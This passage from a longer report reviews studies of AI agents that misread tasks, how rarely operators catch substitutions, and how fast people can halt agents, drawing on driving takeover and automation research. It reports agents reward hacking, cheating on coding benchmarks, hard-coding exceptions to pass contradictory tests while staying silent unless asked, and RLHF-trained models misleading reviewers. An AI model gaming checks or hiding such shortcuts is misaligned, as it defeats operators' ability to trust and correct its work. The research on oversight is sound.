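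A better proxy also reduced the damage. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, β fell smoothly as the proxy model grew, and training it on more comparisons generally improved the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the safe amount of optimisation as dependent on how many comparisons the proxy has learned from. An operator who cannot make an agent weaker may still be able to reduce the damage by describing the task better.

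### Stronger language models and flawed tests

Recent experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned classic grid-world safety tests into text. Even without training on the task, the models often earned a high visible reward while doing badly on a hidden safety objective. Training on the visible reward widened the gap, and this pattern held for models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

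Exploiting a fault can require some competence. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models on coding tasks graded by a faulty evaluator. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the fault at a rate of only 0.08 and scored 0.10 on a measure of how well it modelled the evaluator. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.82 on that measure. But a model that can describe the fault does not always exploit it, and the paper suggests that safety training partly suppresses exploitation.

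Coding benchmarks give more reassuring results. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents one set of tests and checks their programs with a second, hidden set. Strong and weak models both passed almost all the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores shrank as general capability rose, although even the strongest models still had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated on coding problems less often than its weaker ones. Every model, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5, cheated more often when the problem was ambiguous. The benchmark cannot rule out that cheating has merely moved to harder problems.

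These results are consistent with each other if the effect of strength depends on what other information the agent has. The traffic agents of Pan and colleagues had only the faulty reward to guide them. A coding agent also has a written specification and general knowledge of what programmers want, and *SpecBench* attributes the smaller gap to stronger models' better grasp of the intended design. Strength is therefore most dangerous when the flawed objective is all the agent has, or when training rewards nothing else. A vague instruction comes closer to that condition than a detailed one because it leaves the agent to guess.

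### How often agents break rules, and how badly

A lower error rate is only half of what a severity rating needs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured both halves. The researchers, all at Princeton, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench, and ran every task five times. Their safety score is:

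Safety = 1 − P(breach) × E(severity | breach)

The first factor is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity or refunding the right amount. The second is the average severity of the breaches. Very different agents can get the same score. An agent that commits a minor breach (weight 0.25) in 20% of tasks scores 0.95, and so does an agent that commits a breach of the highest severity (weight 1) in 5% of tasks.

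Rabanser and colleagues found that recent leading models broke the rules of the airline tasks much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach. Most breaches were of low or moderate severity, and severe ones were rare. But the researchers warn that a rare severe breach, such as exposing a customer's data, can do far more harm than its frequency suggests. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because good behaviour in 99% of cases could hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

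Unlike the comparison by Pan and colleagues, this one does not hold the error fixed. The 15 models differ in training as well as strength, and each makes its own mistakes. The decline in breaches is good evidence about likelihood, but much weaker evidence about whether a stronger agent does more damage once it has misunderstood a task, particularly because an airline agent that handles one simulated customer at a time has little reach.

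Each model had only 130 runs, five on each of 26 tasks, so the test can miss rare events. If a severe breach occurs in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, a model has a 27% chance of finishing all 130 without one. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks, nearly every agent looked safer on the sound ones, which shows that some of the apparent danger had come from badly specified tests.

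A language model, GPT-4o, judged the severity. It read the record of each run and gave every error a score from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted into three weights:

| Judge's score | Examples in the judge's instructions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 5.5 | Wrong output, recoverable problems, repeated failures | 0.25 |
| Above 5.5, up to 8 | Exposed personal data, security problems | 0.5 |
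| Above 8 | Destructive operations, data loss | 1 |

On this scale, lost data counts only four times as much as a wrong output that someone can easily correct. In the loss model, a change of speed alone multiplied the loss by 83. The scale also stops at 1, so losing a single record and losing a whole database can receive the same weight. It can rank breaches roughly, but to estimate its losses, an organisation would have to replace the weights with its own costs. The judge may also misread a record, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation of the study.

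### Systematic and erratic failures

Two agents with the same error rate can expose an operator to different risks. Suppose an agent looks after ten storage accounts, each with one shared volume. If it fails erratically, with an independent 10% chance of deleting each volume, the operator has a 65% chance of losing at least one but almost no chance of losing all ten. If there is instead a 10% chance that the agent has misunderstood the word "unused" and applies that reading to every account, the operator has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing every volume. The expected loss is one volume in both cases, but the systematic failure does far more damage when it happens.

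Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds of failure by splitting error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance is the scatter among those attempts. If an agent should order 10 units and always orders 15, its squared error is 25, all from bias. If it instead orders 5 or 15 with equal probability, its squared error is still 25, but all from variance.

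The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even across attempts at the same task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more erratic errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

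On this evidence, a long task for a capable agent is more likely to end in an unpredictable accident than in the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets and believe the objectives contained no meaningful error. If an objective is badly specified, they expect that fault to account for most of the remaining error as models improve, because variance and the other sources of bias shrink. A very reliable agent with the wrong idea of "unused" would then delete the shared volume every time.

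Other agents show both kinds of failure. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, 28.0% of model-task pairs produced both a success and a failure within three attempts. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studied 11 model families and found that capable agents often failed by drifting away from a sequence of tools that usually works. On tasks that a model never solved, it tended to take the same wrong path each time.

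*Memphis* (2026) examines such repetition more closely, in a simulated job that includes finding lights and suitable stands. An agent called Sol made the same mistake in the same scenario in all three rounds of testing. In an earlier simulator with different code, 14 of Sol's 16 audited trials had failed because it improvised the stands. The fault therefore probably lay in the agent, though the case study covers only a few dozen trials. Repeated failures can also be hard to see. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an analysis in which coding agents often presented wrong solutions confidently, with no sign of an error.

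Studies also disagree on whether stronger models behave more consistently. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), the most consistent of four models, a version of Claude, was also the most accurate. It solved 58% of a small set of software tasks, while the least consistent, a Llama model, solved 4%. The two studies measured consistency differently, so neither result refutes the other.

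The damage also depends on which parts of the agent's behavior vary between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models and found that agents usually called the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently. The quality of the task description affected consistency more than the choice of model did. The differences in detail did not predict failure, but this may not hold for destructive commands, where one such detail is the name of the thing to delete.

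The two kinds of failure need different tests and safeguards. An agent that fails erratically in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of passing five trials in a row, so five clean runs are weak evidence of reliability. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance, but they note that an agent acting in the world usually cannot undo its actions and try again. An operator can still ask for several plans and compare them before the agent carries one out.

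Comparing plans from copies of the agent does little to catch a systematic misreading, because every copy may make the same one. More trials don't help unless they include the condition that triggers the misreading. In the storage example, the agent would pass a hundred rehearsals on days when the shared volume is attached to a machine, then delete the volume the first time it ran on a day when the volume was unattached.

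## Studies of whether operators notice that an agent did something else

A consistent misreading, such as misunderstanding "unused" in the storage example, is easy to correct once somebody knows about it, but a less expert operator is especially likely to miss a substitution.

### How a substitution escapes notice

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals to do a hiring exercise from a large software company with a coding agent. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so someone had to construct a stand-in for that outcome. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task in a pilot, it built the stand-in from the same columns it then used to make predictions, which made its model's accuracy of about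 90% or higher meaningless.

Suppose an operator asks for a prediction of resignations, and the agent labels anyone who works more than 50 hours a week and rarely meets their manager a "leaver". A model given data on hours and meetings will recover the agent's rule almost perfectly, even if nobody who fits it has ever resigned.

An operator who knows little data science can miss that an agent did something other than what was asked. The agent's notebook looks complete, with code that runs, a chart of the most important factors and a table of results, so nothing prompts the operator to ask what is missing.

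The operator then looks at the accuracy score, which is the obvious check. But the score compares the predictions with the invented outcome, so it doesn't measure how well they predict the real one. Similarly, if an agent fills sales charts with test data, the charts will still pass a check that only confirms they load.

Without an independent check, the operator relies on the agent's own summary. That summary is probably based on the same reading of the task as the work itself, so it may refer to "employees at risk of leaving" when the model has only found people who fit a rule. Even if the summary mentions the rule, the operator has to recognise that this one line undermines the whole result.

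To recognise that, the operator needs the knowledge they delegated to the agent. A data scientist knows that an outcome must not be built from the columns used to predict it, and may ask where the outcome came from before looking at the score. A novice could read the definition of a leaver, find it sensible and approve the model. Running the notebook again wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would produce the same high score.

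### Submitted work and correct work

An organisation with many agents often can't inspect each result, so it may just count the tasks they finish. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, measured how misleading that count can be. He ran each of four models five times on each of 50 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects. He compared how often an agent submitted a patch (a change to the code) with how often the patch passed the project's tests.

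| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs with a patch that passed | Bugs with five patches and no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

An operator who counted submissions would rank GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs. Gemini sometimes ran out of steps without submitting anything, so the operator could at least see that the work was unfinished.

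Mehta calls the cases in the last column silent semantic failures. They account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs. If every run had the same independent 44% chance of success, GPT-5 would fail all five attempts on only about three of the 50 bugs, but it did so on 19. Some bugs are harder than others, so some of this clustering is expected. The patches are better evidence of a repeated misreading. GPT-5's five failed patches for the same bug averaged 0.85 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.53 for patches to unrelated bugs.

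In one bug, the astronomy library Astropy silently converted a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion. Claude interpreted the task as keeping the conversion and adding a warning about a future change. It submitted a patch that did this in all five runs, and all five failed. GPT-5 misread the bug in the same way.

For almost every bug, either all five runs succeeded or none did, so rerunning a doubtful task would rarely have exposed a misreading. An operator who sees the same answer five times will probably become more confident in it, even when it is wrong.

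An operator cannot infer from a submitted patch that there was something to fix. In a smaller test with ten bugs, Mehta repaired the code before the agent started but still gave it the old bug report. Each of the four models edited the already correct code in 60 to 90% of runs.

Mehta acknowledges that the tests are an imperfect measure of what the developers wanted. Eight of the bugs went unfixed in every run, and he regards these as traps in which the obvious reading leads away from the real fix. But a test can also require something that isn't in the bug report, so an agent may fail despite reading the report reasonably. The models are also no longer the strongest available, and all ran in one simple harness.

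### How later work builds on an unnoticed error

Newer models have the same difficulty over longer stretches of work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation, worked on the code it had left after the previous request, and submitted the result when it judged the work finished. Hidden tests then checked the code, but the agent never learned the outcome.

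The agents completed 95% of requests on average when they took them one at a time, starting from correct code. They completed only 51% of the chains, where a chain counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test. In 39% of the attempts, they finished cleanly, without missing a request or breaking a test that had passed earlier. Opus 5.5 did best, completing 67% of chains and finishing cleanly in 56% of attempts.

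Simple compounding explains most of the loss. If an agent gets 4.6% of requests wrong, its chance of getting 20 in a row right is 0.954²⁰, or 39%. An operator who judged the agent by single requests would see a success rate of about 95% and might not expect most runs of 20 to contain an error.

The errors also make later requests harder. This table gives the share of requests that three of the models completed, by the number of earlier requests in the chain that were still failing:

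| Model | None failing | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Part of this decline occurs because the requests that come after an error tend to be harder anyway. To separate the two effects, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' correct code. The agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than they did on the code with the unnoticed error. When the agents' own code had passed the hidden tests, they built on it almost as well as on human code, with an average gap of one point.

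The agents rarely found their old mistakes. They eventually repaired only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed, depending on the model. In the loss model, if an error enters at the third request and stays unnoticed, its stopping time runs through the remaining 17 requests. The operator may then have to correct both the error and the work built on it.

These results cover every kind of mistake, and many are not specification errors. Nine of the ten models failed most often by breaking something the request had not asked them to touch. Agents also left out parts of the request, which is a specification error. The benchmark therefore shows how unnoticed errors spread, but its failure rates would overestimate how often agents misread a request.

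An organisation might ask a second agent to review the first one's work. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by having each of the ten models judge 1,090 pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs. The GPT models were stricter but rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. An operator would get little protection from the lenient models and would soon have reason to ignore the strict ones' objections.

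### Expert and novice reviewers

Training on human preferences can make a model better at exploiting human reviewers' weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that people with limited time approved wrong answers more often after such training. The model had become more convincing but no better at the tasks. The study is now old and concerned single answers rather than agents' actions, but training that rewards whatever a reviewer approves still creates the same incentive.

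Ma and colleagues used the hiring exercise to compare people with different levels of expertise. They gave designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists 30 minutes each with the same agent. Experts more often broke the task into parts, questioned assumptions and redirected the agent. Novices more often left important decisions to the agent and then struggled to judge its work. Eleven of the 20 notebooks contained the circular prediction, and only 15 had a trained model.

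Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. A manager who measured only how much of the notebook was finished might therefore have preferred the less reliable work. Ma and colleagues found that people who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but independent ratings of their notebooks were no higher.

The study was small, and the researchers present its findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The time limit probably encouraged delegation, since job applicants had been given several days for the same task. The study is better evidence of how experts and novices work than of how much their error rates differ.

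People who know the business but not the method can miss even simple substitutions. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals without programming or data science experience to find flaws in an AI's analysis of sales data. The participants read plain-language explanations without seeing the code. They knew that the AI often made mistakes, had to restate its method in their own words and could earn a bonus for doing well. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five participants noticed. All ten missed some other flaws that could have led to bad decisions.

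The participants found explicit mistakes more easily than omissions. For example, nobody named a factor that the AI should have added to its sales model. This makes substitutions harder to detect, because an agent that answers a narrower question may make no visible mistake in the part it does answer.

People with programming experience have this difficulty too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes wrote code that visibly failed and sometimes introduced a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence of a defect. For instance, if a discount should apply only to orders above $100, testing a $150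 order shows that the discount works, but not whether it wrongly applies to an order of exactly $100.

Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several said they checked less after the system had done well or when they were in a hurry. Some did so deliberately, while others realised they had done so only after a mistake surfaced. A person who supervises a reliable agent therefore gets less practice at noticing errors and less reason to look for them.

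Experts can also miss many errors even when they are asked to look for them. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of language models that rate teaching videos, experts flagged 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At these rates, if 10 out of 100 ratings were wrong, experts would flag four or five of the wrong ones and nine of the correct ones, so about two thirds of their objections would be mistaken. That share would be higher if errors were rarer.

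Reviewers also don't always act on the errors they notice. The experts had rated the videos themselves, and they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's rating contained a planted error and in 17% where it was correct. Judging a teaching video is very different from reviewing a database command, so the 44% is not an estimate for agents in general. Still, it suggests that an operator should measure how many errors an expert catches before assuming the expert will catch nearly all of them.

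Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 code changes that agents had proposed to popular open-source projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Some maintainers may have looked at the code without commenting, so the share that nobody checked could be much smaller. But agents wrote 72% of the review comments, so a recorded review does not always involve a person. If only the 39% with a recorded review were checked at all, and reviewers caught 44% of the errors in them, review would have caught 17% of all errors. The 39% and 44% figures come from different kinds of work, so this calculation only illustrates how much missing reviews can reduce the share of errors caught.

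### When the answer is right but the method is wrong

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied experts who had time to examine an agent's work closely. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on routine research tasks, and discussed particular failures with its members. They also interviewed people who build, use and study agents. This method shows in detail how an error got past a check, but it does not measure how often that happens.

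In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average those values across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The team found the substitution only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the result.

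Suppose five flies move at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres a second. Their average speed is 10, so an agent that uses only the third fly's speed still gets the right answer. If the agent takes the same shortcut in the next experiment and picks a fly that moves at 12, its answer is 20% too high. Checking the first answer would not have warned the operator about the second error.

In another example, files had to match frame by frame. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs, and the plot looks plausible. A biologist who knows how a fly walks can catch some alignment errors by checking that its left and right legs alternate, though a shift of one frame can leave that pattern intact.

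More complete records don't necessarily make such errors easier to find. Passi and Singh cite an earlier study in which a system of five agents answered a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. An operator who had to read that much for every answer would lose most of the time delegation was meant to save.

Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have enough control over it. In the systems they observed, builders put more effort into pause buttons and approval prompts than into helping people understand the agent's work. They conclude that builders and employers should share responsibility for oversight with the individual user. Their cases support their account of the problem better than their recommendations, because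 they do not test whether the recommended changes lead people to catch more errors. The laboratory's members were also looking for faults in agents, and an ordinary user who wanted only the average speed would have had less reason to investigate.

### What helps an operator notice

An operator can write tests before the agent starts, while it is still clear what they want. The tests must distinguish the requested method from a likely substitute. For the fruit flies, a second data set in which one fly moves much faster than the rest would expose an agent that uses a single fly to represent the group. A test that only compares the final answer with a known value may miss this substitution.

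Cuadron and Gupta measured the value of a simple outside check. Whenever a request failed the hidden tests, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. A repaired error no longer harmed the next request. However, repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test, by 3 to 9 points.

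More specific feedback worked better. With two models, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as repeating the bare message three times. Infrequent false alarms did little harm. Rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced completion by at most two points. Cuadron and Gupta therefore advise users to try out a result before they issue the next request. Even a novice can do this when the fault is visible, such as an error on a page, but trying out the result is much less useful when the page neatly displays the wrong data.

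The check must come from outside the agent, because an agent that misunderstands a bug can write a test for the wrong behaviour and then satisfy it. When Mehta told GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before changing any code, its success rate stayed at 44%, and the number of bugs on which it submitted five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16. Reliable outside tests also make reruns useful, because they can identify a good patch when there is one. With three attempts per bug and the project's tests to choose among them, GPT-5 could fix 58% of the bugs instead of 44%.

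Agents can also be asked to explain their interpretation before they act. Mehta tested this too, asking agents to state their understanding of the bug and their plan for fixing it. Success rates barely changed, going from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5 and from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude. But no person read or answered the statements. An Astropy maintainer who saw that Claude planned to keep the conversion could have corrected it in a sentence. The experiment shows that agents don't reliably correct themselves by explaining a plan, but it didn't test how many misreadings a person would catch.

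Agents can also report a substitution afterwards. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no correct program could pass. Some agents passed anyway by adding an exception that returned the wrong answer for that test's input only. When Ghosh asked for a final report that included anything the user should know, the agents disclosed the exception in all 55 cases. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cases.

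Asking for such a report takes little effort, but the tasks were small, all the models came from one developer and the wording encouraged disclosure. The result also concerns exceptions the agent had written into its own code. An agent that takes "unused" to mean unattached would have nothing unusual to disclose. An operator can get more from the report by asking for specific facts that a misreading would change, such as which volumes the agent deleted, how it decided they were unused and when each was last attached.

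Assisted review helps the person judge the result. In a second survey, with 18 professionals, Virk and Liu divided the AI's explanation into clear steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing task this way noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten before. When the explanation also listed alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, even where they had little to do with the flaw. Virk and Liu attribute the mixed results partly to alternatives that were too technical for the participants to judge, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions.

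A language model can act as the assistant, but it works better when the substitution is obvious. In Ghosh's experiment, another model that read only the final reports identified all 55 exceptions and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Accuracy was only 53% in Cuadron and Gupta's review test, where the wrong programs came without an admission. In ordinary software projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. Developers may reject good advice, so the adoption rate doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that AI review leaves people with many suggestions to sort through.

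In debate, a more elaborate form of assistance, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. It could help a novice if one model points out a choice the novice would have overlooked. It helps less when both models misread the task in the same way. In Mehta's experiment, for seven of the 50 bugs, at least three of the four models submitted wrong patches in all five runs. Research on agents that deliberately try to mislead their reviewers deals with a harder problem, which requires stronger safeguards than those described here.

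## Studies of how quickly people can stop an automated system

An operator who notices an error still has to stop the agent, and the damage can keep growing until the halt takes effect. The loss formula treats this interval as a single number, T. The interval consists of several delays with different causes, and a measure that shortens one may not shorten the others.

### The parts of stopping time

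The time needed to stop an agent is measured from the error's first effect. Some time passes before a signal appears, such as an alarm or a failed job. The operator then has to notice the signal, understand it, decide to intervene and act, for instance by revoking the agent's credentials. Finally, the halt has to take effect, which can take a while if the agent has already queued more commands.

Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting one storage volume a second. The times below are invented.

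| Part | What mainly sets its length | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal appears | Alarms and logging | 30 s | 30 s |
| The operator notices | Whether anyone is there, and how the alert reaches them | 60 s | 60 s |
| The operator understands | Knowledge of the system and the task | 60 s | 600 s |
| The operator decides | Confidence and authority | 30 s | 120 s |
| The operator acts | Practice and access to the controls | 10 s | 60 s |
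| The halt takes effect | Design of the agent and its environment | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | | 210 s | 890 s |

In this example, the expert responds more than 11 minutes faster than the novice, mostly by understanding the signal sooner. But 110 seconds of the total response time depend on the alarm, whether the operator is at the screen, and the system's design. If the agent can reach only 100 volumes, both the expert and the novice lose all of them.

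Expertise can also shorten the second part when the signal is faint, because an expert may spot an odd line in a log that means nothing to a novice. If the error produces no signal, a confident operator has no reason to look for it, as with the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

People can take a long time to decide to stop a machine, even when the danger is obvious. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a fatal accident at a Massachusetts station where, for more than twenty minutes, riders passed a man caught in an escalator. A marked stop button was within reach and required no expertise or permission to use, but nobody pressed it until a transit employee arrived. Someone who has to stop a colleague's agent in the middle of a production job has more reasons to hesitate.

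### Why watching an automated system is hard

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing about industrial plants and flight decks, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can leave people with a harder job than the one it takes away. She observed that designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, which is difficult if human judgement was not good enough to run the process.

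Her paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment. Citing Mackworth's 1950 work on vigilance, the study of how well people keep watch for rare events, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She gave no detection rates, so the half hour is a rough guide. She concluded that rare faults need an automatic alarm with a sound, although someone then has to notice when the alarm itself breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

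Supervising a reliable agent is this kind of job, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning without being prompted. The paper suggests this was because they delegated small tasks that the agent finished quickly and they could check at the end. Not watching would be riskier with a long task or one that changes live data.

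Bainbridge also explained why a person who has only been watching takes over badly. Plant operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to step in lacks that feel and must act on very little information. Their skills have also faded from disuse, and an unusual fault demands more skill than normal work does.

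She thought the right response depended on how fast the failure develops. If the process can safely run for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. If it fails within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Between these extremes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised often on a simulator. The same reasoning applies to software agents, where the operator must be able to stop the agent before it does unacceptable damage.

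### Takeover times in automated cars

Researchers have timed the human parts of this sequence in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In almost all of them, people sat in a simulator, often doing something else, while the automation drove, until an alert or a hazard required them to take over. The takeover time ran from the alert or hazard until they braked, steered or pressed a button.

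The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest in a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Comparisons within the same studies show what made drivers faster or slower:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the automation reached its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
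| Eyes closed, compared with alert and unoccupied | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of available time suggests that some drivers responded slowly because they had time to spare, so a takeover time is not always the fastest response a person can manage.

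Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and warned against designing for the average driver, because takeover times have a long tail of people who need much more time than the mean. But giving everyone a very long warning can make matters worse, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. From 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average from the studies, which mostly used simulators.

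These figures are too optimistic for software agents. A driver is already in the seat, can see the road and knows how to brake. An agent's operator may be in a meeting when the alert arrives, and may then have to read a log to find out which of several agents caused it. Takeover time also runs only from the signal to the driver's first input, so it excludes any delay before the signal and any time needed after the input to make the car safe. Car-safety engineers use controllability classes to grade separately whether the driver then avoids harm.

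Even a 2.72-second response would be too slow for some agents. The fast agent in the loss model, which affects 400 items a second, would affect almost 1,100 in that time, and the slow one five or six. For an operator who joins an agent hours into a task, the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's plant operators spent learning what the plant was doing may be a better guide than any driving study.

The direction of the effects in the driving studies probably applies to operators of AI agents better than the number of seconds does. A busy operator should notice an audible alert sooner than a line on a dashboard, and someone who has rehearsed revoking an agent's credentials should do it faster the second time.

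Incident records give less detail about timing but more about real deployments. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented incidents and found that what users could see, stop and undo depended on how much the agent did between points of human involvement, which is a choice made at deployment. The paper distinguishes failures in which users had no timely chance to intervene from those in which an intervention did not work. The first kind calls for earlier signals or a slower agent, and the second for controls that reliably halt the agent.

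### Approving each step

If people can't stop an agent in time, the organisation can make it ask for approval before every step, so that it can't do damage until someone agrees. This works only while the reviewer can keep up with the requests.

Suppose an agent proposes a command every 10 seconds and a careful reader needs 30 seconds to understand each one. In an hour, the agent proposes 360 commands and the reader gets through 120, leaving 240 that would take two more hours to read. If the agent instead waits for each answer before preparing the next command, it completes 90 commands an hour, a quarter of its normal pace. To keep up without slowing the agent down, the reader would have to read each command in 10 seconds, or in 2 seconds when supervising five such agents.

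A single approval can also cover far more than the reader realises. A one-line command may start a script that can delete thousands of files before the reader has worked out what the line meant. If the system only notifies the reader and does not wait, even a quick and attentive person can review an action only after it has happened.

People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the same post, in which Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding session where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early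 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make an automatic check the default in place of the prompts. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was plainly dangerous, so it would be easier to catch than a misreading that looks like a sensible step.

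Claude Code's users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those they were asked to approve. Some of these rejections must reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste, so the figure is not the rate at which users caught errors. It still suggests that people pay more attention when they review a few decisions about what to do than when they review hundreds of commands. The misreading is also easier to see in a plan to "delete every volume that is not attached to a machine" than in the command that deletes volume 4417.

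### Automated detection

The main way to compensate for reviewers who are slow or act out of habit is to have software handle the steps that must happen quickly. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes systems that monitor an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and then either halt the agent or refer the case to a person. The need for such a system grows with the stakes of the agent's actions, how hard they are to reverse, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. Because no single check catches everything, the paper recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

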